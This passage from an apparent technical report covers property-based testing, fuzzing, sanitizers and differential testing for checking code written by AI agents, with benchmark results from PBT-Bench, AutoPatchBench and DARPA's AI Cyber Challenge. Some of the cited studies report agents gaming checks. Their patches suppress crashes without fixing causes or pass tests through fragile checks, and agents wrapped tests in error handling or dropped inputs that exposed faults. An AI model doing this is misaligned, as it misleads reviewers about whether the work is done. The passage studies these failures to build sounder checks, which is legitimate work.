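The simplest checkable statements are individual tests. Contracts go further by stating conditions that the program checks as it runs, and logical specifications go further still because a proof tool can verify them for all inputs. The most complete specifications are written in specialized languages and contain enough detail to generate the code. Lahiri reports that one system of this kind has produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats.

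More complete specifications take more work. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, a full formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Lahiri proposes starting with a few checks where a misreading is most likely, then adding more where reliability matters. Even partial conditions can be useful. In a collection of real bugs from Java projects, conditions that language models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one bug in eight.

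Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the user's intent, which only the user really knows. People aren't very good at reviewing abstract properties. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers misjudged half of the incorrect properties that a tool had inferred from running Java programs. Concrete questions like TiCoder's may be easier to answer, although neither study compares the two tasks directly.

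Experts also make such mistakes. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but it didn't require the result to include all the common elements, so an empty list always satisfied it. An automated check found the gap by testing the specification on deliberately altered outputs.

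## Property-based testing

A tester that can recognize a failure still has to find an input that causes one. In property-based testing, someone writes a property and describes the valid inputs, and a library then searches for an input that makes the property fail. Since QuickCheck appeared in 2000, programmers have written similar libraries for many other languages. The most widely used is Hypothesis, for Python. Its developers released a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories in April 2026.

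### A test for the interval program

A Hypothesis test for the interval task takes only a few lines:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

LOW, HIGH = -2**31, 2**31 - 1

@st.composite
def intervals(draw):
    start = draw(st.integers(LOW, HIGH))
    end = draw(st.integers(start, HIGH))
    return (start, end)

@given(st.lists(intervals()))
def test_merge(xs):
    assert accept(xs, merge(list(xs)))
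```

The function `merge` runs the candidate, and `accept` is the full property from the discussion of oracles. Python's built-in integers never overflow, so this oracle can't have candidate B's bug. Candidate B would have to be written in another language, such as Java, and `merge` would pass the data to it. The candidate receives a copy of the list, `list(xs)`, because the specification doesn't forbid reordering the input.

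`intervals` is the generator, known as a strategy in Hypothesis. It draws a start from the whole 32-bit range, then an end no smaller than the start. The `@given` line makes Hypothesis fill `xs` with lists of these intervals. By default, Hypothesis generates 100 inputs, runs the test on each, and reports any exception, including a failed `assert`.

The first input that breaks candidate A may be a list of eight intervals with ten-digit endpoints, only two of which matter. Hypothesis therefore shrinks it. It tries simpler versions of the input, such as shorter lists and smaller numbers, and keeps a version whenever the test still fails. A trace in older Hypothesis documentation shows a failing list going from [64] to [32], [16], [8], [4], [3], [2] and finally [1]. For candidate A, shrinking leads to a counterexample such as this:

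```
xs = [(0, 2), (1, 1)]
```

Candidate A returns [0,1] and loses the integer 2. It gives the right answer if either interval is missing or if the first one ends at 1, which suggests that it fails because one interval lies inside the other. A small counterexample also makes a false alarm easier to recognize, because a person can work out the correct output by hand.

Hypothesis shrinks an input by simplifying the choices the generator made and then running the generator again, so the smaller input still satisfies the generator's rules. A tool that edited the finished list might turn [1,1] into [1,0], which isn't a valid interval, and report a failure that isn't evidence of a bug. Hypothesis then reruns the smallest failing input to check that the failure is repeatable.

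### Dependent inputs and sequences of operations

An interval's start can't be larger than its end. A tester could draw the two independently and call `assume(start <= end)`, which discards any input that breaks the condition. Hypothesis replaces discarded inputs without counting them toward the 100, so a test that accepts only even integers runs about 200 times. For a list of ten pairs, far more inputs would be discarded, because half of all random pairs are in the wrong order and all ten would be in the right order only about once in a thousand tries. `intervals` avoids discarding inputs by drawing the start first and then an end that is at least as large, which is also how the Hypothesis documentation builds ordered pairs.

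Other inputs are harder to generate. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, a coding agent wrote a test for a function in JAX, a machine-learning library, that averages numbers over groups of devices. The groups must include every device exactly once, and a random list of lists almost never does. The agent's generator gave each device a random label and grouped devices with the same label, so every input it produced was valid.

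Some faults appear only after several operations in a particular order, so the generator has to produce sequences of calls. Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* explains how to do this. The tester writes a rule for each operation, and Hypothesis chains the rules together in random order with random arguments. A precondition on a rule can stop Hypothesis from, say, dividing by a number that is currently zero. The tester can also add invariants, checks that run after every step.

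The example in Hypothesis's documentation is a small database that stores sets of values under keys. The test's rules create a key, create a value, save a value under a key, delete a value from a key, and compare the database with a Python dictionary that receives the same changes. New keys and values go into pools, called bundles, that later operations draw from. Without these pools, a random deletion would rarely hit a key that an earlier step had used. If someone disables the line that deletes values from the dictionary, the comparison fails, and Hypothesis shrinks the failure to a short program that creates one key and one value, saves the value under the key, deletes it, and runs the comparison. The fault in this case is in the dictionary, but a database that failed to delete would produce the same sequence.

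The interval program keeps nothing between calls, so single lists are enough to test it.

### How the generator decides the outcome

A generator that can produce every valid input may still almost never produce one that causes a failure. Suppose a generator simpler than Hypothesis's makes two intervals from four endpoints, each equally likely to be any 32-bit integer, and puts the smaller endpoint of each pair first.

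Candidate A fails when one interval lies inside the other. If the four endpoints are all different, the smallest is equally likely to be paired with any of the other three. Paired with the second smallest, it gives two separate intervals. Paired with the third, it gives a partial overlap, and paired with the largest, it gives an interval that contains the other. One input in three therefore exposes candidate A. (Drawing each end from the start upward, as `intervals` does, would lower this to one in four if every draw were uniform.)

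Candidate B fails only when the interval that starts first ends at exactly 2,147,483,647. The chance that one of the four endpoints has this value is about 4/2<sup>32</sup>, and the interval containing it starts first in a third of cases. The chance of failure is therefore about 3 in 10 billion per input, so a tester would need more than 3 billion inputs on average to find the fault.

Now suppose the generator sets each endpoint to the largest integer 5% of the time. The probability that exactly one endpoint has that value and belongs to the interval that starts first is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>3</sup> × 1/3, or 5.7%. Inputs in which both intervals end at the largest integer add about 1%. In total, about one input in 15 exposes candidate B, and a test of 100 inputs would miss it about once in a thousand runs.

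The 5% rule works because whoever chose it already knew about candidate B. It does nothing for a program that forgets to merge adjacent intervals such as [1,3] and [4,6], because endpoints scattered over four billion integers are almost never adjacent. Small endpoints expose that fault easily but can't expose candidate B. The table gives the approximate share of inputs that expose each fault:

| How the generator picks endpoints | Candidate A | Candidate B | Program that leaves adjacent intervals separate |
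|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from 0 to 9 | 1 in 5 | never | 1 in 10 |
| Uniformly from all 32-bit integers | 1 in 3 | 3 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 billion |
| From all 32-bit integers, with the 5% rule | 1 in 3 | 1 in 15 | 3 in 10 billion |
| From 0 to 9 for half the inputs, from all 32-bit integers with the 5% rule for the rest | 1 in 4 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 20 |

The mixed generator finds all three faults. It is slower to find the one in candidate B, which a run of 100 inputs would miss about 3% of the time.

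Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* argues that people are bad at this tuning because they aim at the bugs they already suspect. The tester therefore chooses which inputs are possible, and Hypothesis sets how often each one appears. Its integer strategy favors the ends of the range and mixes numbers of very different sizes, so the short test above is far more likely to find candidate B than it would be with uniform draws. The library also copies parts of earlier inputs, which helps find bugs that need two equal values, and since April 2025 it has used constants from the program's source code.

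These defaults can't help with inputs that the tester has ruled out, for example by allowing only small endpoints to keep the output readable. The documentation recommends using the most general strategy possible and narrowing it only when the tests become too slow. The developers change the distribution whenever they expect an improvement, so a team that has measured how well its tests catch faults should keep the same version of the library or measure again after an upgrade.

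### Language models as test authors

Thinking of properties and writing generators takes skill, which is one reason many programmers don't use the method. Early language models weren't much help. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), GPT-4, the best of three models, wrote correct tests for 21% of the properties in the documentation of 40 Python functions.

Newer models do much better. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 problems, with 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. A language model proposed the bugs, and the researchers kept those that the library's own tests missed and that a property-based test could find. An agent receives the faulty library, its documentation and the existing tests. It gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails with the bug present and passes without it.

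Each model worked under two prompts. The open-ended one asked for a test that fails on the current library and didn't mention property-based testing. The guided one told the model to use Hypothesis, listed common types of property, and asked for at least five tests covering the documentation broadly. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Bugs found, open-ended | Bugs found, guided | Problems with at least one bug found, open-ended | Problems with at least one bug found, guided |
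|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 90.0% | 79.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | 88.3% | 63.0% |

With the guided prompt, the share of bugs found rose by 42 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and fell by 8 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Opus 4.8 could already write good property tests, but with the open-ended prompt it usually stopped after exposing one bug. The guided prompt includes a list of property types, but Opus 4.8 improved just as much with a shorter prompt that told it only to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. Qwen 3.6 Plus improved by 18 points with the shorter prompt and by another 7 with the full guidance.

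A tester needs only one counterexample to reject a candidate. By that standard, Opus 4.8 did just as well without guidance, and three of the other models in the table did better without it. But the last two columns make the models look better than they would on candidates with fewer bugs, because each problem contained 3.65 bugs on average. The share of all bugs found is a better guide for a candidate with a single subtle fault, and the guided prompt helped most models on that measure.

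Neither measure counts false rejections. A test with a wrong expected result fails on both the faulty library and the repaired one, so PBT-Bench gives it no credit. If used as an acceptance test, such a test would reject every correct candidate. In a sample of bugs that agents missed under the open-ended prompt, 59% of the misses involved a wrong expected result, compared with 21% under the guided prompt.

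Most of the misses under the guided prompt came from the generator. In 31% of them the test used `assume()` to discard the inputs that trigger the bug, and in another 31% it drew values from the wrong range. One library mishandled duplicate values, and a test for it began with `assume(val1 != val2)`. Hughes had described the same mistake in tests that required two keys to differ. Jing and colleagues suggest that prompts should warn against it, but they haven't tested whether a warning helps.

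A generator that produces the right kind of input can still miss a bug if the test tries too few inputs. For one bug in a library for finite-field algebra, an agent's test drew the right kind of polynomial, but only some random seeds produced a failing one within the limit of 200 inputs. Another bug affected about 70% of calls that used one dictionary-like object to update another, but it went mostly unnoticed because agents rarely tested that call.

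Combining tests from different prompts caught more bugs. Sonnet 4.6 with the guided prompt found 87% of the bugs in at least two of its three runs. Adding the tests it wrote under the open-ended prompt raised this to 95%, and pooling eight models under both prompts raised it to 99.5%. Most of the gain came from giving one good model a second prompt, which is easy to do.

PBT-Bench contains only bugs that property-based tests are suited to finding, so it can't be used to measure how much these tests add to fixed tests on ordinary work. Holloway, Wang and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, measured this on short Python programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 had written for HumanEval and the similar benchmark MBPP+. Of the programs that passed the unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property-based test written by a language model. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs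 that also passed a private test suite failed the property-based test. The researchers had different models write the tests and found that the rates did not result from models judging their own programs.

A failed property can also mean that the property is wrong, so these rates are upper limits on the share of wrong programs the tests caught. But in a manual audit, 26% of the failures exposed faults in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. This is a serious problem for fixed tests that take their expected results from a reference solution, because every candidate must then repeat the mistake to pass.

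### Real bugs and false alarms

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, let a coding agent choose which properties to test in 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, wrote Hypothesis tests, ran them, and decided whether each failure was a bug or a mistake in the test. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers set aside the fifth that a model scored lowest, reviewed 50 drawn at random from the rest, and judged 28 to be valid. They considered 16 of those worth reporting to the packages' maintainers. Of the 21 reports that received a perfect score under their final scoring method, 18 were valid. The agent cost $5.56 per report, or roughly $10 per valid bug.

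One property was that samples from the Wald distribution, which is defined only for positive numbers, should never be negative. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, sometimes returned negative samples because of rounding errors, and its maintainers accepted a fix. Another property was that the function `easter()` should always return a Sunday. This property failed for some years in the Julian calendar, but the maintainers explained that the behavior was intended, which the agent could not have learned from the code.

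A passing test can mislead as well. A companion article, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped all of it in error-handling code, which hid any failure. The agent noticed this when it reviewed the test. Once it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

Naziri and colleagues gave the same agent a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and ran it on ten large programs, including compilers, databases and the remote-login software OpenSSH. Of the 180 bugs they reported, maintainers have confirmed 65 as new. Another 44 were real, but others had already reported them. Maintainers have rejected only 3, and the rest await an answer. According to labels that a language model assigned and a second model partly checked, 78% of the properties came from documentation and 14% from code, which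 are both good sources.

The rejection rate was low largely because the failures were filtered before being reported. A language model discarded those that looked like false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced every remaining bug. When they sampled 30 failures without this filtering, only 9 were real. Both studies tested mature software, where real faults are rare and mistakes in the tests therefore cause a larger share of the failures. An agent's new code probably has more faults, so a larger share of its failures should be real. Even so, a team that rejected code for failing any property, without first confirming that the property was correct, would reject a lot of correct work.

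An agent that revises its own tests can exclude the inputs that expose a fault. While testing the PyTorch function `ifftshift`, an agent found and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. A team that ran only the final tests would accept a candidate with that fault. Naziri and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's reports and recording the inputs it excludes.

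Some documented properties are hard to check from a program's output. The manual for the job scheduler cronie defines which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie's output doesn't show how it read a given line. The agent tested this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum cronie allows, before the line. If cronie then reported an error, it had read the line as another setting.

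Naziri and colleagues also compared the agent's tests with fuzzers built for particular kinds of program, running each tool for 12 hours. They counted the branches each tool reached, which are the paths code can take at each decision. The agent's tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches as the leading fuzzer on two C and C++ compilers, and 85% as many on the PostgreSQL database. The fuzzers had an advantage in these comparisons because the agent's tests covered only 30 features of each program. On 50 PyTorch functions, where all the tools had the same targets, the agent's tests reached more branches than either fuzzer.

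On the compilers, one fuzzer found 23 crashes, another found 4, and the agent's tests found 4 that neither fuzzer had. But most of the bugs the researchers reported were wrong results, and these fuzzers check only for crashes or, on PostgreSQL, for one fixed relation between queries. The researchers suggest combining the methods by generating inputs with a fuzzer and checking the results against properties from the documentation.

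## Fuzzing

A property-based test usually tries a few hundred inputs. A fuzzer may run for hours or weeks and try many millions, and it uses the results of earlier runs to choose later inputs. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). Several organizations now also use fuzzing to check security patches that AI agents write.

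### The search loop

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they favor inputs that make the program run new code. They work in a loop:

1. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, such as real files or inputs from existing tests. These form its corpus, the collection of inputs it builds on.
2. It picks an input from the corpus and mutates it, for example by flipping bits, deleting a stretch of bytes, or splicing in part of another input.
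3. It runs the program on the result. Instrumentation, extra code that the compiler inserted beforehand, records which branches the program takes.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input as a failure.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Otherwise it discards the input.
6. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

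Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average to get past the check. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that gets one byte right, because the program then goes on to check the next one. If each mutation replaces one of the four bytes at random, the fuzzer needs only about 4,000 attempts.

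### The harness

Someone has to write a harness, a small function that turns the fuzzer's bytes into a call to the program. For the widely used fuzzer libFuzzer, this is a C or C++ function that receives an array of bytes. A harness for a C++ version of the interval program could look like this:

```cpp
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    std::vector<Interval> xs;
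    for (size_t i = 0; i + 8 <= size; i += 8) {
        int32_t a, b;
        memcpy(&a, data + i, 4);
        memcpy(&b, data + i + 4, 4);
        xs.push_back({std::min(a, b), std::max(a, b)});
    }
    merge(xs);
    return 0;
}
```

Every eight bytes become one interval, with the smaller number first, so the candidate receives only valid input.

A fuzzer can't find faults in code that its harness never reaches, however long it runs. Google (2024) had language models write new harnesses for OSS-Fuzz projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, and found 26 new vulnerabilities. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades, and the existing harnesses couldn't reach it. Another was in a function of the cJSON library that a human-written harness already tested. When an agent submits new code, the tester should therefore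 check that some harness calls it before treating a clean run as evidence for the code.

### Sanitizers

Many serious errors don't crash a program. Meta (2025) gives the example of a C function that copies its input into a buffer with room for eight characters. A longer input overwrites neighboring memory, but the program may keep running with no sign of the error. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler adds to stop the program and report such errors. AddressSanitizer (ASan) detects invalid memory access, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) detects several other operations that the C and C++ standards leave undefined.

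Candidate B shows why the choice of sanitizer matters. In C and C++, signed integer overflow is undefined, so UBSan would report it as soon as the fuzzer tried [5, 2147483647] and [7, 9]. ASan would not, because the program never accesses invalid memory. In Java, the sum wraps around by definition, so there is no error to report.

The same thing happened in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and fix security bugs automatically. *SoK*, an analysis of the final (Zhang, Park et al., 2026), found that only one of the seven teams handled a planted signed overflow in a video decoder, because it needed UBSan instead of ASan. Some sanitizers can't run together, so a tester may need several builds of the same candidate.

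### Wrong answers that don't crash

Even with sanitizers, the main limit of fuzzing is that it passes wrong answers when no property is stated. Candidate A could run under the harness above for a month with every sanitizer on and never fail.

The remedy is to put the property into the harness. Replacing the line `merge(xs);` with this one makes the program stop whenever the output is wrong:

```cpp
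if (!accept(xs, merge(xs))) abort();
```

A fuzzer treats this deliberate stop like any other crash and would find candidate A's fault almost immediately. The harness now does the same job as a property-based test. The remaining differences are mostly practical. Property-based libraries build typed values, run for seconds, and shrink failing inputs to a readable form, so they suit a check on every submission. Fuzzers work on bytes, use coverage to guide their choice of inputs, and suit long runs on code that reads complicated or untrusted data. Some tools do both. Hypothesis, for example, lets an external fuzzer supply the bytes from which its generators build values.

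Stating the property to test remains the hard part. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Drescher's conference talk *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (2026) connects the growing interest in such bugs with memory-safe languages like Rust, which prevent many of the errors that sanitizers catch. Its case study builds special oracles for bugs that bypass site isolation, the browser feature that keeps websites apart.

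Proof is becoming a practical alternative to fuzzing for some security properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved such properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs in the process that had gone undetected for years.

### Structured inputs and the limits of coverage

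Flipping bytes works poorly on programs that read source code or other structured text, because most changes cause a syntax error and the program stops before running the code that comes after parsing. A grammar-based fuzzer instead uses a set of rules describing valid inputs, either to generate a whole input or to mutate an existing one by replacing one valid piece with another.

Even with valid inputs, a coverage-guided fuzzer can reach all the code and still miss bugs. Candidate A fails on [1,10], [2,3] and succeeds on [1,3], [2,6], but it takes the same branches on both. Once the fuzzer has tried the second list, coverage gives it no reason to look for the first.

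Project Zero (2026), Google's security research team, describes a bug in libxslt, a library for transforming XML documents, that appears only when the result of one function, `document()`, becomes the input of another, `generate-id()`. A fuzzer that has called each function separately has already covered the relevant code. If it then produces an input that contains both calls but doesn't connect them, it discards that input because it covers no new code, even though the input is closer to triggering the bug. Random combinations will eventually connect two calls, but the search takes much more computation when a bug needs three or more.

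Mutation also fills the corpus with near-copies, since each new input keeps most of the old one. Project Zero therefore tried restarting the fuzzer at regular intervals with an empty corpus. Each new run worked alone for one phase, then added the useful inputs that earlier runs had saved and continued for a second phase of the same length. In week-long experiments on an old version of libxslt, the runs with restarts found more distinct crashes, and found them sooner, than either of two ordinary runs. One-hour phases worked better than ten-minute phases.

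The two ordinary runs had the same settings and a week of machine time each, yet one found five distinct crashes and the other found two. A clean result from a single run may therefore be partly luck. For an acceptance test with a fixed budget, a few shorter runs, each started fresh, seem a better use of the time than one long run, although this evidence comes from a single library.

### Checking security patches

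When an agent submits a patch for a crash that a fuzzer found, the crashing input becomes the first test. But a patch can block that input without fixing the underlying fault, so it should also survive further fuzzing. And because an agent could stop a crash by deleting the feature that caused it, someone has to check that the program otherwise behaves as before.

Meta's benchmark AutoPatchBench applies all three checks. It contains 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers found in C and C++ projects, each with a verified human fix. A patched program must compile and no longer crash on the original input. The benchmark then fuzzes it for 10 minutes with the harness that found the bug. Finally, the benchmark runs the patched and human-fixed versions on various inputs from fuzzing and compares their internal state, including return values and local variables, after the patched function returns.

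Meta tried several language models on the 113 simpler cases, in which the cause of the crash lies within one function. The models produced patches that passed the first check for about 60% of the bugs, but patches that passed all three checks for only 5% to 11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate, for instance, fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

Meta also had security experts examine 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the 10 minutes of fuzzing. Only 5 were correct. The behavioral comparison with the human fix accepted all 5, but it also accepted 7 of the 39 wrong patches. It rejected the other 32, or about four in five. Llama 4 Maverick had produced 73 patches in all. If only these 44 survived fuzzing, then fuzzing had rejected 29, or about two in five of all the wrong patches.

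These results come from early-2025 models and a basic patching program that could change only one function, so they are better evidence about the checks than about what agents can do now. The comparison also had flaws. For example, it counted the two programs' behavior as the same if both timed out. Like the SWE-ABS tests, it depends on a correct human fix. A team without one can compare the patched program with the old program on inputs that didn't trigger the bug.

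Some of the patches were shortcuts that changed or removed code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause. Meta saw more of these when it asked a model to try again within the same conversation. Meta suggests letting the model answer that it can't fix the bug, though this might lower the success rate.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours looking for vulnerabilities in C and Java projects and patching them without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required a patch to compile, pass the project's functional tests, and stop every known crashing input for the vulnerability it claimed to fix. These included inputs from the organizers and rival teams that the patching system had never encountered, so a patch that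 blocked only the input its own system had found would probably fail.

The guide also banned "Superman defenses", its term for unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example was removing every call that releases memory to fix a double free, a bug in which a program releases the same memory twice. It also barred patches from starting a separate process to escape the sanitizers. Such rules need human enforcement, and the organizers reserved the right to audit submissions after each round.

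The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. According to DARPA, the teams found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how often wrong patches pass the usual checks. They gave the crashing inputs to two simpler agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had them write patches. Two reviewers examined every patch that compiled, stopped the known crash and passed the functional tests. They found that 20 of the 53 patches by the coding agent Claude Code were wrong, and 26 of the 57 by an agent specialized in security.

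Some patches put an arbitrary limit on a loop instead of fixing the reason it never ended. Others secured one setting of an XML parser and missed another. More fuzzing could expose these incomplete fixes, because another input can still trigger the bug. A patch that made an image library produce the wrong colors at the edges would still get through because it caused no crash, and the functional tests missed it too.

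The competition offers mixed evidence on whether fuzzing a finished patch helps. Two teams briefly fuzzed theirs. All the patches submitted by one team, Shellphish, were correct, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to which challenges it patched. The other team, Fuzzing Brain, had an accuracy of 23.3%, and most of its errors came in bursts on one or two challenges.

The final also exposed practical problems that could affect an acceptance test. One bug crashed the program only on its second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away valid counterexamples. In a PDF library, an easily triggered timeout kept interrupting the search and hid other bugs. The tester should therefore rerun the whole search after an agent fixes the first failure in a candidate, since the fix may let the fuzzer reach more code.

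### CodeMender and newer models

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that writes security patches and checks them itself. The agent's tools include fuzzing, differential testing and solvers that reason about code mathematically. A language model also compares the old and new code to judge whether the program still does the same thing, and the agent revises the patch if it doesn't. In one case the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the agent traced the cause to code elsewhere that tracked XML elements incorrectly. By October 2025 CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers had reviewed each one first.

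Since July 2026, Google has passed crashes from OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, at first only for memory errors in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram write that each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functional tests before maintainers see it. Google engineers also review the patches during the trial phase. Neither announcement gives the share of patches that reviewers rejected, so it is hard to say how well the automatic checks work without human review.

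Newer models still write patches that satisfy tests without fixing the cause. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities. Both models had a low rate of complete fixes. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths or added fragile checks that passed the tests, and sometimes subtly changed how the application behaved. The researchers chose severe and difficult cases, so the rate for ordinary bugs is probably higher.

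### A fuzzer and a language model on the same code

Language models can also search for vulnerabilities directly, which raises the question of whether fuzzers are still needed. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines. BigSleep is a language-model agent that reviews new code once a day and writes test cases for the bugs it finds. The results for April to September 2026 depend heavily on what one counts:

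| What counts | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

BigSleep's total included many configuration problems with little effect on security. Many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates that the tracking system missed, because the same bug can crash a program in slightly different ways. The last row is the fairest comparison, and it shows the two systems nearly tied. Groß did not compare costs, since Google had not tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

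Only 25% of the specific bugs the two tools reported were the same. That figure probably understates how similar the tools are, because developers may fix a bug that one tool reports before the other finds it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated about 60% overlap in what the tools could find.

If these percentages are shares of all the distinct vulnerabilities that either tool found, then with an overlap of 25%, the 45 and 37 vulnerabilities would include about 66 distinct ones, and a team using only BigSleep would miss 21 of them. With an overlap of 60%, there would be about 51, and the team would miss 6. Adding the fuzzer is worthwhile in both cases, but it would add more than three times as many vulnerabilities at the lower overlap. Groß recommends using both methods.

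The AI Cyber Challenge suggests where language models help. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours at a time on the challenge's 63 planted vulnerabilities, and it found 34. The teams' systems, most of which combined fuzzing with language models, found 22 that it missed. Several of those needed input that matched a complicated pattern or was correctly compressed. A model can work out such input from the code, but random changes almost never produce it. The teams also missed some bugs that the ordinary fuzzer found, mostly because of engineering problems such as full disks and broken setups.

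The two methods can also help each other during a search. Most teams gave their fuzzers inputs written by a model, including failed attempts, because a fuzzer can sometimes turn a near miss into a crash. Some also used the fuzzer's coverage to show the model which code still needed attention.

A second language model may also add new findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a study by the company Echo in which three models examined the same three projects. Of 121 distinct potential issues, only one was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model. The models had produced 446 findings before Echo removed duplicates, false alarms and other unusable reports, so each extra tester adds false alarms as well as real failures.

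## Differential testing

A fuzzer finds wrong outputs only if the tester can supply the correct ones. Differential testing gets them from a second program. The tester runs both programs on the same input and investigates every difference.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL used differential testing on C compilers. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers compiled them, and the system compared the output of the compiled programs. Nobody had to work out the correct output in advance, so people spent time only on the tests where the compilers disagreed. A failing program was typically 500 to 600 lines long. The system cut it to a few lines by removing pieces and recompiling, sometimes more than 10,000 times.

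Most of the bugs were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison, not in its own.

### A second interval program

For the interval task, the second program can be the simple model that marks every covered integer, written here in Python:

```python
def slow_merge(xs):
    marked = set()
    for start, end in xs:
        marked.update(range(start, end + 1))
    result = []
    for n in sorted(marked):
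        if n - 1 in marked:
            result[-1] = (result[-1][0], n)
        else:
            result.append((n, n))
    return result
```

The program is practical only for short intervals, so these three inputs use nothing longer than ten integers:

| Input | Marking program | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3], [2,6] | [1,6] | [1,6] | [1,6] |
| [1,10], [2,3] | [1,10] | [1,3] | [1,10] |
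| [2147483640, 2147483647], [2147483642, 2147483643] | [2147483640, 2147483647] | [2147483640, 2147483643] | both intervals, unmerged |

The output [1,3] in the second row shows that candidate A is wrong. In the third row, all three programs give different answers. If the tester could compare only the two candidates, the third input would show that something was wrong, but accepting either would be a mistake.

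### Choosing the second version

When an agent rewrites existing software, the old program is the obvious reference. McKeeman recommended this for replacing a compiler, and said the test should flag every result that differs from the old compiler's, even a correct one, because customers may depend on the old behavior. Using the old program as the reference assumes that people want its behavior, bugs included. Comparing old and new versions also works for smaller changes. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how Google engineers run two versions of their code on the same input to fill gaps left by ordinary test cases.

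Testing against a slow, obvious program like `slow_merge` relies on the assumptions that simple code is more likely to be right and that the program's author understood the specification. Writing such a program is easy for a single function but often impractical for a large system.

An established tool saves that work, and its users have probably found its worst bugs already. But it may solve a slightly different problem. An interval library designed for real numbers would keep [1,3] and [4,6] separate, because 3.5 lies between them. Comparing a correct candidate with that library would produce a false alarm for every adjacent pair.

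A human patch for the same issue can be the reference in a benchmark, as in SWE-ABS, but new work rarely comes with one.

The last option is to compare several candidates. This has become easy because agents can write many solutions to the same task. If the specification allows only one answer, a disagreement proves that at least one candidate is wrong. McKeeman suggested running a million tests on competing compilers and counting how often each one disagreed with the majority. The developers of a compiler that disagreed could then fix it or prove the majority wrong.

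### Deciding whether two results match

Two correct C compilers may handle undefined behavior differently, so when a program produced different results, DIGITAL's system reran it with added checks for violations such as shifting a number by too many bits. If a check failed, the system discarded the test.

The tester has to decide which effects to compare. Return values are rarely enough for a program that also writes files, updates a database or sends messages. But comparing too much causes false alarms. For example, AutoPatchBench's comparison included local variables, which a correct alternative fix could easily set differently.

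If a program may return search results in any order, the tester should sort both outputs before comparing them. Sorting the outputs for the interval task would hide a real fault, because the specification requires sorted output.

Programs that use random numbers or the current time may produce different output from one run to the next. Giving both versions the same random seed and a fixed clock helps, but two correct programs may still use the random numbers in a different order. The tester then has to compare something more stable, such as the distribution of results over many runs.

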